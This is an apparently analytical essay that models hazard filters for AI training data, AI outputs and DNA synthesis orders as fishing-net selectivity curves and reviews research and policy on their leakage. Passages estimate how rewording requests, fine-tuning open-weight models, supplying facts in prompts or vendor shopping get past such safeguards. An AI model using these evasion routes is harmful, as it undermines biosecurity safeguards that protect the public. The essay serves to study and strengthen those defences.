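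| Filter | Level-7 items passed (of 1,000) | Level-5 items blocked (of 100,000) | Level-5 items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 6, s = 0.5 | 119 | 11,900 | 88,100 |
| t = 5, s = 0.5 | 18 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| t = 6, s = 0.25 | 18 | 1,800 | 98,200 |

Lowering the threshold to 5 prevents 101 misses, but the filter blocks another 38,100 milder items, nearly 380 for each miss prevented. Halving the errors prevents as many misses, and the filter blocks far fewer milder items than before.

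However, the sharper filter also passes the most level-5 material of the three. This is sub-threshold passage, so reducing it requires lowering the threshold rather than improving the classifier.

How much that matters depends on the harm each item can do. In the original case, 88,100 milder items pass, about 740 for each of the 119 misses. If a level-7 item does 1,000 times as much harm as a level-5 one, most of the harm that gets through comes from the misses. If it does only 100 times as much, most comes from the milder items. This assumes that harms add up, but milder items might do more harm in combination.

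The curve alone cannot give the total leak. If n(h) is the number of items at each level, then

items passed = sum over all levels of n(h) × (1 − P(blocked | h))

The curve supplies only the second factor. If the stream held 10,000 level-7 items instead of 1,000, the same filter would pass 1,190 of them. So two developers could run identical filters and end up with very different amounts of dangerous material in their models.

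### Shifting the curve or sharpening it

An experiment with real filters shows a similar difference between moving a threshold and improving the sorting. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train small language models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small would not show dangerous abilities clearly enough to measure.

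For most of their results, they used the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They also varied the threshold so that the filter removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens (words or parts of words), and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They did this with two kinds of classifier, one that judged whole documents and one that judged each token. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with the token filter consistently lost less ability in biology, and the document filter could not match this at any threshold.

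Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole document, as if a net had to keep or release a whole shoal. Fish are already separate, but a developer can choose how finely to divide text before filtering, and that choice affects how sharply the filter separates unwanted text from the rest.

A lower threshold can still partly make up for a weak classifier. Rathi and Radford found that even low-quality classifiers could be highly effective if the threshold was low enough and the developer had enough computing power for training. Lowering the threshold also reduces precision, as in the second row of the invented case.

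### What the formula assumes

The derivation makes several assumptions, and neither nets nor filters meet all of them.

| Assumption | Trawl | Hazard filter |
|---|---|---|
| The property has an agreed unit | Yes, length | No |
| One number captures what matters | Nearly, within a species | Often not |
| Moving the line leaves the sharpness unchanged | Not if the range grows with the mesh | Only if errors are equally large at every level |
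| One curve fits everything in the stream | No, it differs by species | No, errors differ by language, topic and format |
| Each item's error is independent | Partly, since fish in one haul share its conditions | No, copies of a text get the same score |
| The items do not react to the line | Nearly, apart from slow evolution | No, people can reword |

A net also selects fish by the size and shape of their bodies, and a hake cannot narrow its skull to get through a mesh. A writer, however, can reword a text to change its filter score without changing what a reader could do with the text.

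### A scale without a unit

Hazard has no standard unit of measurement, as fish length does. A US advisory board ran into this problem in 2006, when it considered how companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the board found that scientists had no consensus on how to define the sequences that screeners should look for.

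Selection ranges from different scales cannot be meaningfully compared without a common unit. One developer might rate two groups of items at 5 and 7, and another might rate the same groups at 10 and 14. The second developer's selection range would be twice as wide even if both filters blocked the same items. Developers can instead use a shared set of test items and compare the share of each group that their filters block, because that share does not depend on the ratings.

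The choice of scale also affects whether moving the threshold changes the sharpness. FAO applies Baranov's principle to the logistic curve too, so L50 and the selection range grow in proportion to the mesh. Enlarging the mesh by 20% on a net with an L50 of 30 cm and a range of 5 cm raises the L50 to 36 cm and the range to 6 cm. In the filter model, raising t by 20% does not change the range.

The filter's apparent advantage depends on how we draw the axis. If we plot the net's curve against the logarithm of length, a larger mesh shifts the curve without changing its shape. Likewise, moving a filter's threshold shifts its curve without changing its shape only on a scale where the errors are equally large at every level, and we can't assume that a given classifier's scores form such a scale.

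Errors in scores between 0 and 1 are almost certainly uneven, because a score of 0.99 has hardly any room to rise. Analysts often convert such scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. If the errors are even on that scale, moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts the curve by 0.4, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 shifts it by 2.4. The second step is slightly smaller on the original scale but moves the curve about six times as far.

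Hazard also has more than one dimension. The US government's 2024 framework for screening DNA orders suggested criteria for adding to the list of worrying sequences. *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, summarises them as the evidence that a sequence contributes to disease or toxicity, how widely people know what it does, and how easily someone could misuse it. A sequence can rank high on one criterion and low on another, so comparing it with a single threshold requires deciding how much each counts. Two careful experts could choose different weights and disagree about which sequences the filter missed.

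### Errors far above the line

The most dangerous items lie far above the threshold, where the formula is least reliable. Wileman and colleagues list both a logistic curve and one based on the normal distribution, and the two are hard to tell apart near L50. Three units above the threshold in the invented case, a filter with logistic errors would let through about one item in 400, while one with normal errors of the same standard deviation would let through about one in 2,100. A developer who tested the filter mainly on borderline items could not tell which figure was more accurate.

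The curve might even fall at the highest hazard levels. The formula can't produce such a fall because its scores rise one for one with hazard. FAO explains that for longlines, which catch fish on baited hooks, the fit between mouth and hook alone would give an S-shaped curve, but fish also prefer prey of certain sizes, which can make the curve bell-shaped. A filter's curve could fall for a comparable reason if the most dangerous texts were also highly technical and the classifier had learned from few texts of that kind. Only testing the filter on such texts would show whether this happens.

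### Many curves in one stream

A threshold that suits English web pages may be wrong for another language or for computer code, just as a mesh that suits cod may be wrong for sole. Suppose the classifier in the invented case rates text in one language a point too low on average. The curve for that text moves one unit to the right, so L50 is 7 and half of the level-7 items pass.

If a tenth of the level-7 items are in that language, total misses rise from 119 to 157, and nearly a third of them come from that tenth. That share grows with the hazard level, reaching about 45% at level 9. A single curve fitted to the whole stream would hide this, and it would not be quite logistic. Moussa and colleagues similarly needed a mixture of three logistic curves to describe whiting in one codend.

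Filters also repeat their errors more consistently than nets do. Two fish of equal length can meet a mesh at different angles, and a fish that fails to escape may try again. But a classifier normally gives identical text the same score every time, so a 12% miss rate means that it misses 12% of a varied group of items, not that it misses any one item 12% of the time. If a training set contains a thousand exact copies of a dangerous document, the filter will block all of them or none.

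Running the same filter twice therefore doesn't help, but a second classifier with different errors can. In the invented case, two classifiers with the same curve, independent errors and thresholds at 6 would together pass only 14 of the level-7 items and block 22,400 of the level-5 ones. That is better on both counts than one classifier with its threshold at 5. Real classifiers often learn from similar examples, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain.

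### People who look for the gap

A user whose request fails can reword it and try again. Suppose each new wording of a level-7 request drew an independent error. With the threshold at 6, a single attempt would have a 12% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success would be 47% in five attempts and 92% in twenty. With the threshold at 5, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 30%.

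Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that recognises the subject whatever the wording will block most versions, so the true chance of getting through could be much lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give. It could also be higher, because people learn from each refusal and share what worked. The selection curve gives the chance that one item gets through on one pass, but an operator with persistent users needs to know the chance over a series of attempts. Limiting the number of attempts, or banning users after several refusals, would reduce that chance without changing the curve.

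### A screen with a real size threshold

Companies that make synthetic DNA work from a sequence the customer sends. Many first compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. US policy on this screening has long included a length threshold, counted in nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. This hazard screen does sort by size, and because nucleotides can be counted exactly, its selection range for length is zero.

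Length is a poor measure of hazard, though, since most long sequences are harmless. The length threshold only determines which orders must be screened, and a second filter then checks their content. The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) recommends a rule called Best Match for this second filter. The screening software takes each stretch of the order, initially 200 nucleotides long, and finds the most similar known sequence. If that sequence belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the stretch is a "sequence of concern", unless it also occurs in an unregulated organism. The supplier should check that anyone ordering a sequence of concern has a legitimate use for it.

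A lower length threshold means more orders are screened, but it also produces more false alarms. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, after taking scientific advice on how to make it as harmless as possible. Epstein and colleagues note that suppliers at the time reportedly did not screen orders of under 100 nucleotides because of the risk of false positives. Most suppliers sold short pieces rather than whole genes, so a low threshold would have covered much of the trade. False alarms are expensive when an expert has to review each one. Partly to save that cost, two large manufacturers proposed a fully automatic screen in 2009, but they withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective than the methods many firms already used.

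US policy has since moved the line down, at least on paper.

| Date | Measure | Shortest sequence to screen | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Guidance from the health department | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| April 2024 | White House framework | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 on 13 October 2026 | Buyers with federal life-science funding |
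| November 2026 | New national policy | 50 nucleotides | Buyers with federal life-science funding |

The 2024 measure, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from the White House science office (OSTP), made most of the voluntary guidance a condition of federal research money. In January 2025 the new administration rescinded the executive order behind the framework, and in May 2025 another order called for a revised version within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues describe the funding requirements as "countermanded", while the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the May order did not explicitly rescind the framework.

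The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late and about three weeks after the original date for the 50-nucleotide threshold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to federally funded buyers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified. They must also check who their customers are and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

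NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Under the 2023 guidance, each organisation was supposed to define and document its own criteria, so two suppliers could apply the same length threshold and still disagree about what to flag. The new policy gives screeners something like the standard rule that fishery inspectors use to measure mesh. NIST's duties depend on available funds, which are uncertain.

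### Orders that never meet the screen

DNA screening works only on the orders it examines, just as an escape window in a trawl works only on the fish that reach it. The new policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, a 2026 paper, cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. If the same share of worrying orders went unscreened, a screen that caught 95% of the worrying orders it examined would catch only 71% of the total. The unscreened share could be smaller, because many suppliers screen every customer. NTI stresses that nothing requires them to, and it wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers all suppliers.

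Laboratories can also make DNA on benchtop machines. The policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins has warned that many older machines are already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not oblige them to.

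In the same report, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but objects that a length cutoff leaves out short pieces, which someone could combine. HHS had already acknowledged this in its 2023 guidance and asked suppliers to consider all of a customer's orders together, including orders placed over time, rather than each sequence alone. This is harder when the orders go to different companies, and HHS encouraged suppliers to develop secure ways to detect such cases together.

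Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that an industry consortium standardised its screening partly to discourage "venue shopping", where a buyer tries one company after another until one sells without screening. They also warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that evade screening, so a policy that relies on fixed lists could soon be out of date. Lowering the minimum length for screening does not solve that problem, because these orders are screened and still misjudged.

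*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. A buyer who knew which companies fell short could still go straight to one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also aims for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which providers might let an order through. The length cutoff has to be public so that suppliers can follow it, but other parts of the screen can stay confidential. Under the 2023 guidance, for instance, manufacturers of benchtop machines should not store certain databases of sequences of concern where users could extract them.

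## How much do training-data filters let through?

A training-data filter can leak in two ways. Hazardous documents may get past it, and the finished model may still have some knowledge of the target domain, the subject matter the developer wants to keep out. The model's knowledge matters more and is easier to measure. Researchers train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then give both the same test. Counting the leaked documents would mean searching hundreds of millions of passed documents for the ones the filter missed.

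Many of these tests offer four answers to each question, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. A simple measure of what survives is

share remaining = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

A value of 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing, and 1 means the filter made no difference to the score. The value doesn't measure the share of hazardous documents that got through, because a model can learn a fact from one surviving copy or work it out from harmless text.

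### A word list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a filter and its effects. The filter was meant to keep a language model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for that biology, the researchers used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote to cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

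The first stage of the filter is a list of words. Llama 3.3, an open language model, picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target domain. Removing those that were too common in general biology papers left 6,178 terms, including some as broad as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The filter sets aside any document that contains at least two of them.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads only the documents that the word list set aside. The filter removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105, and otherwise returns it to the training set. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

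The classifier's job is to rescue harmless documents. It can't catch anything that the word list missed, so for hazardous documents

recall = share set aside by the word list × share of those that the classifier catches

If the list set aside 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier caught 90% of those, recall would be about 88%. The 98% is a contact probability, like the share of fish that reach an escape window.

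O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two phases, a main phase on about 410 million web documents and a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The word list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main phase, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in the final phase. Their "strong" filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. Their "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used both the word list and the classifier and removed 4.96% of the documents.

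O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier's threshold raised from 0.0105 to 0.5, which cut removals to 2.02% of documents in the final phase and 0.94% in the main phase. Of the final-phase documents that the word list flagged, about 22% therefore scored above 0.5 and 47% scored below 0.0105. The other 31% scored in between, so the choice between the two thresholds determines whether they are removed. The team released this model, but their main results do not cover it.

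### Where the 98% comes from

The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* reports 44% precision at 98% recall for the word list. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly attributes those figures to O'Brien's "hazardous biology classifier". The figures are weak evidence of how much hazardous text the list misses on the web.

The test used three kinds of document. Some were scientific papers from the collection that supplied the word list, though not the same papers. Others were a language model's rewrites of such papers as articles, lectures or exams. The rest were web pages that Llama had labelled as hazardous or harmless. On the papers and rewrites alone, the list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58%. Including the web pages raised recall to 98.2% and lowered precision to 44%.

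However, the web pages all came from a set that the word list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. At 98.0% recall, the list missed about 194 of the 9,782 hazardous papers and rewrites in the test. Adding 1,027 hazardous web pages did not change that number, while adding 6,637 harmless ones produced 6,637 more false alarms.

The 98% therefore shows that terms from one collection of papers are good at finding other papers from the same collection. It doesn't measure whether they catch a web page that explains something hazardous in plain words. The list let through about 375 million documents in the main phase, and the test included none of the web pages among them. If one in 10,000 of those documents were hazardous, about 37,500 hazardous documents would have reached the model.

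The precision figure doesn't apply to the web either, because hazardous documents are much rarer there than in the test, where they made up over a third. Of about 75,000 web pages that the word list had set aside, Llama labelled only 11% as hazardous. If those pages were typical and Llama's labels were correct, about 30 million of the 35 million documents that the strong filter removed in the main phase were harmless.

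### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tested them in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test of 868 WMDP-Bio questions, which left out those that other models could all answer from the options alone. The second, called cloze, never showed the model the options side by side. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

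| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Share remaining | Cloze | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | | 36.3% | |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 58% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 50% | 26.8% | 16% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 57% | 25.7% | 7% |
| Both stages | Word list | 36.8% | 65% | 25.2% | 2% |

After filtering, half or more of the above-chance score remained on the multiple-choice test, but almost none remained on the cloze test. A model that can compare the options may be able to spot the right one without knowing the subject, a problem with many multiple-choice tests. If that explains the gap, the cloze results better reflect what the models knew.

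The scores in the table are too close to rank the four filters. With 868 questions, chance alone shifts a score by about 1.6 percentage points either way, roughly the size of the differences between the filters. All four clearly did better than no filter, and they reduced performance elsewhere only slightly. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 44.9% and the filtered models scored between 43.2% and 44.8%.

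The filter's main advantage over other safeguards is that it is harder to undo. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further (fine-tune). Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers from the target domain, and the models resisted better than those with other safeguards in all but one comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring back the hazardous knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

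*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of such a fine-tuning run at only about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think collecting the text would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. But they did not test how good the text has to be.

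### A better classifier that made a worse filter

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried filtering a wider domain covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six classifiers. The one that needed the least computation searched for names from a list, and another looked at pairs of neighbouring words. A third used two language models, one specialised in hazardous text. If the specialised model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one did, the document was probably hazardous.

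The two best filters were a small language model trained on labelled examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that followed written instructions. Chen and colleagues had no documents with known labels to compare them on, so they had Claude write some. Claude's answers to WMDP questions served as hazardous documents, and its answers to ordinary science questions served as harmless ones. Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96 and the small model 0.94.

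Running Sonnet over a whole training set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier to scan everything. They tested three filters: the small classifier alone, the classifier plus the list of names, and a two-step filter that added Sonnet. They then trained new models on the filtered text. Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. The two-step filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge, and the model's score for such knowledge rose slightly.

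The small rise might be due to chance, but the lack of any reduction is a serious failure for a filter that included the best classifier. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote. They also suspect that hazard is too subtle to define in written instructions, but that a classifier can learn to detect it from examples.

They chose the small classifier alone and varied its threshold. At 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. The share remaining is

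(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, which means about 67% remained. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the remaining share could plausibly be between about 59% and 75%. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and the share might be quite different for a stronger model.

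This threshold and O'Brien's 0.0105 are on different scales, so only the filters' effects on the models can be compared, and only loosely, because the two teams used different questions and models. On multiple-choice questions, both filters left at least half of the above-chance score.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Models can learn about a subject from short passages in documents on other subjects. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases occasionally quoted in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens. In one version of their token filter, the model uses the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token.

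In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing individual tokens caused a compute slowdown of over 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute.

The figures of 7,000 and 30 probably overstate the difference between the two filters, because a model's error falls only slowly as computing increases. Suppose, for illustration, that error is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05. The token filter would then raise the error on medical text by about 56% (7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56), and the document filter would raise it by about 19% (30^0.05 ≈ 1.19). The first increase is about three times the second, whereas the computing figures differ by a factor of about 230.

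The filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. When asked ordinary health questions, models trained with token filtering often gave false or incoherent answers, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less damage to these answers.

Lowering the threshold reduces ability in biology more than in other sciences, because biology is the most closely related to medicine. At the threshold with the best F1 score, token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences. As Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold until the filter removed half of all tokens, the models got worse at everything, including text unrelated to medicine. Larger models recovered some of this loss, because they can learn the same things from less text.

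As in Anthropic's study, the classifier with the higher test score made the worse filter. The document classifier had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier, but the token filter separated medicine from biology better. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because one measures accuracy on whole documents and the other on individual tokens. Among token classifiers, those with higher scores did make better filters.

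Token filtering was also harder to undo than document filtering. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, and compared the number of tokens this took with the number needed to undo RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, while token filtering that replaced the medical tokens took 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over the methods they tested, so its durability may depend on the model, the subject and the method it is compared with.

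Besides filtering out unwanted knowledge, a developer can train against it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training set and interrupted training at intervals with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

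### A filter with almost no misses

Knowledge that survives a text filter could come from hazardous documents that the filter missed or from harmless documents that teach some of the same things. These two sources are hard to tell apart in web text. Proteins allow a cleaner test because public databases record which organism each one comes from, so a developer can remove every protein labelled as viral without relying on a classifier.

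Maiwald and colleagues did this with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. They scored it by rank correlation, where 1 means the model ranked the mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements did.

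| Gain in rank correlation from the smallest model to the largest | Unfiltered | All viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filter did not harm predictions for other proteins. But the filtered models still achieved 36% of the unfiltered models' gain on viral proteins (margin of error 13% to 60%), even though their training data contained no proteins labelled as viral. They must have learned this mostly from the rest of the data, which included some close relatives of viral proteins. This is sub-threshold passage, not a failure to recognise viral proteins, so a more accurate filter of the same width would not stop it. Maiwald and colleagues also tried a wider filter that removed the close relatives.

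The effect varied greatly between virus families. In the largest model, the filter lowered the correlation by 0.34 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. In general, the correlation fell most for the families that the unfiltered model predicted best, so a small drop may mean that the model had little knowledge of that family even without the filter.

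Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models took more computing, but even the most expensive case cost between $47 and $79. The sequences needed for fine-tuning are in public databases.

### Filters in released models

Developers of released models seldom give enough detail to estimate how much hazardous material their filters let through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Two of the six had one to three sentences on it, three had a paragraph, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a section. Some of these passages concerned later stages of training rather than the main one. The developers of the other four models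 may have filtered their data without saying so.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that, for its 2025 open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

To test the cuts, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing hazardous questions, as they had with gpt-oss. If the cuts had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than its general ability would suggest, but it did not. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and add that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology, either.

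Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, but the comparison most directly tests halving the biology data, which is a weak filter. If OpenAI chose the half to drop at random, its selection curve within those datasets was flat, like that of a net that keeps half of the fish whatever their length. Nearly all the facts that appear in many documents would survive. The result therefore provides little evidence about a filter that removes most hazardous documents and leaves the rest. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

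Disclosures from 2026 are not always fuller. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" among the safety measures for a new model called Beam, a phrase that could easily suggest broader filtering than the report describes. The filters removed sexual and other "not safe for work" material and personal data. The report leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs, and its account of the filtering does not mention weapons.

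Some developers of biological models say more precisely what they removed. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins, and its developers found that it became much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

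The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), also from November, still ranks data filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models. Fine-tuning can undo filtering for under $100, but the alternatives are even easier to undo. The framework also notes that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities, so developers can't be sure what to filter.

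### What the filter never touches

Other researchers have filtered toxic and harmful text from training data to change how models behave rather than what they know, but this sometimes made the models easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues compared a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and examples of harmful answers in the prompt corrupted it much more easily. They suggest that a filter can remove most of the documents containing a fact about a virus because there are few of them, but a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text.

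A training-data filter also does not screen what a model later reads in its prompt. To test whether filtered models could use such text, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the target domain. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. The filter had kept hazardous facts out of the models but had left them able to use such facts when a prompt supplied them.

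A model that searches the web can also find material that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so a model that only repeats what it finds may add little danger. It could add more if it combines sources or explains them to someone who could not understand them alone. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that a model lacking knowledge of a field might also search it badly. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this in large models.

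One defence, circuit breaking, did work in the test with abstracts. It retrains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts the model's internal processing, and models treated this way failed to answer even when given the abstract. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

The ability to use supplied facts can even be an advantage for a model that stays on the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Other users could still paste in hazardous text found elsewhere, and the developer would then have to rely on the filters that check requests and answers.

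## What happens when the threshold on a model's outputs is moved?

A developer who changes the threshold of a training-data filter has to retrain the model before the change takes effect. With a filter on requests and answers, the developer can change the threshold overnight, and the new one applies to the next question a user asks. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter, which had blocked almost everything since the model's release two months earlier.

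### How the filter learns where the line is

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts from a written set of rules that the company calls a constitution. The rules define which kinds of content the filter should block and which it should allow. A language model writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers add variety by rewording and translating them. They then train classifiers on the examples. A developer who wants to change what the filter blocks can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

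One classifier reads the request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate exceeds the threshold. A single score above the threshold is enough to stop an answer, so a long harmless answer is more likely to be stopped than a short one. If each paragraph of harmless text had an independent 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, a twenty-paragraph answer would have about a 0.2% chance of being stopped.

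Sharma and colleagues found that the filter raised the share of ordinary user traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In their test of 10,000 prompts designed to draw out hazardous answers, the model complied with 86% without the filter and 4.4% with it.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and reported that it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. Their classifier judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look innocent without the question. Checking every exchange this way takes a lot of computing, so a classifier that needs less computing screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. The full system needed about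 a fortieth as much computing as a single classifier that read every exchange in context. As with O'Brien and colleagues' word list, the first stage limits the recall of the whole system.

A filter that blocks only one request in 2,000 can still block far more harmless requests than hazardous ones. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are hazardous, and the filter catches 95 of those. It would block 50,000 requests a day in total, more than 500 harmless ones for every hazardous one.

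### What a false alarm costs, and what a miss costs

Whether 500 false alarms for each catch is too many depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a request is hazardous, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the request costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hazardous. If the scores from O'Brien and colleagues' classifier were true probabilities, their threshold of 0.0105 would mean treating a miss as about 94 times as bad as a false alarm.

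For Fable 5, Anthropic lowered F, the harm done by a false alarm. When a classifier fires, the system usually passes the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests go to a model called Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and should still get a useful answer to most legitimate questions. If this cut F to a fifth of its earlier value, the developer in the example above could block anything with more than a 0.02% chance of being hazardous.

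A fallback also changes M, because the filter now prevents only the harm from the extra help that Fable 5 would have given beyond what Opus 5 gives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and that Opus 5 can't assist a malicious user as much. Opus 5 also has its own filters, which may still block a request that Fable 5 hands over.

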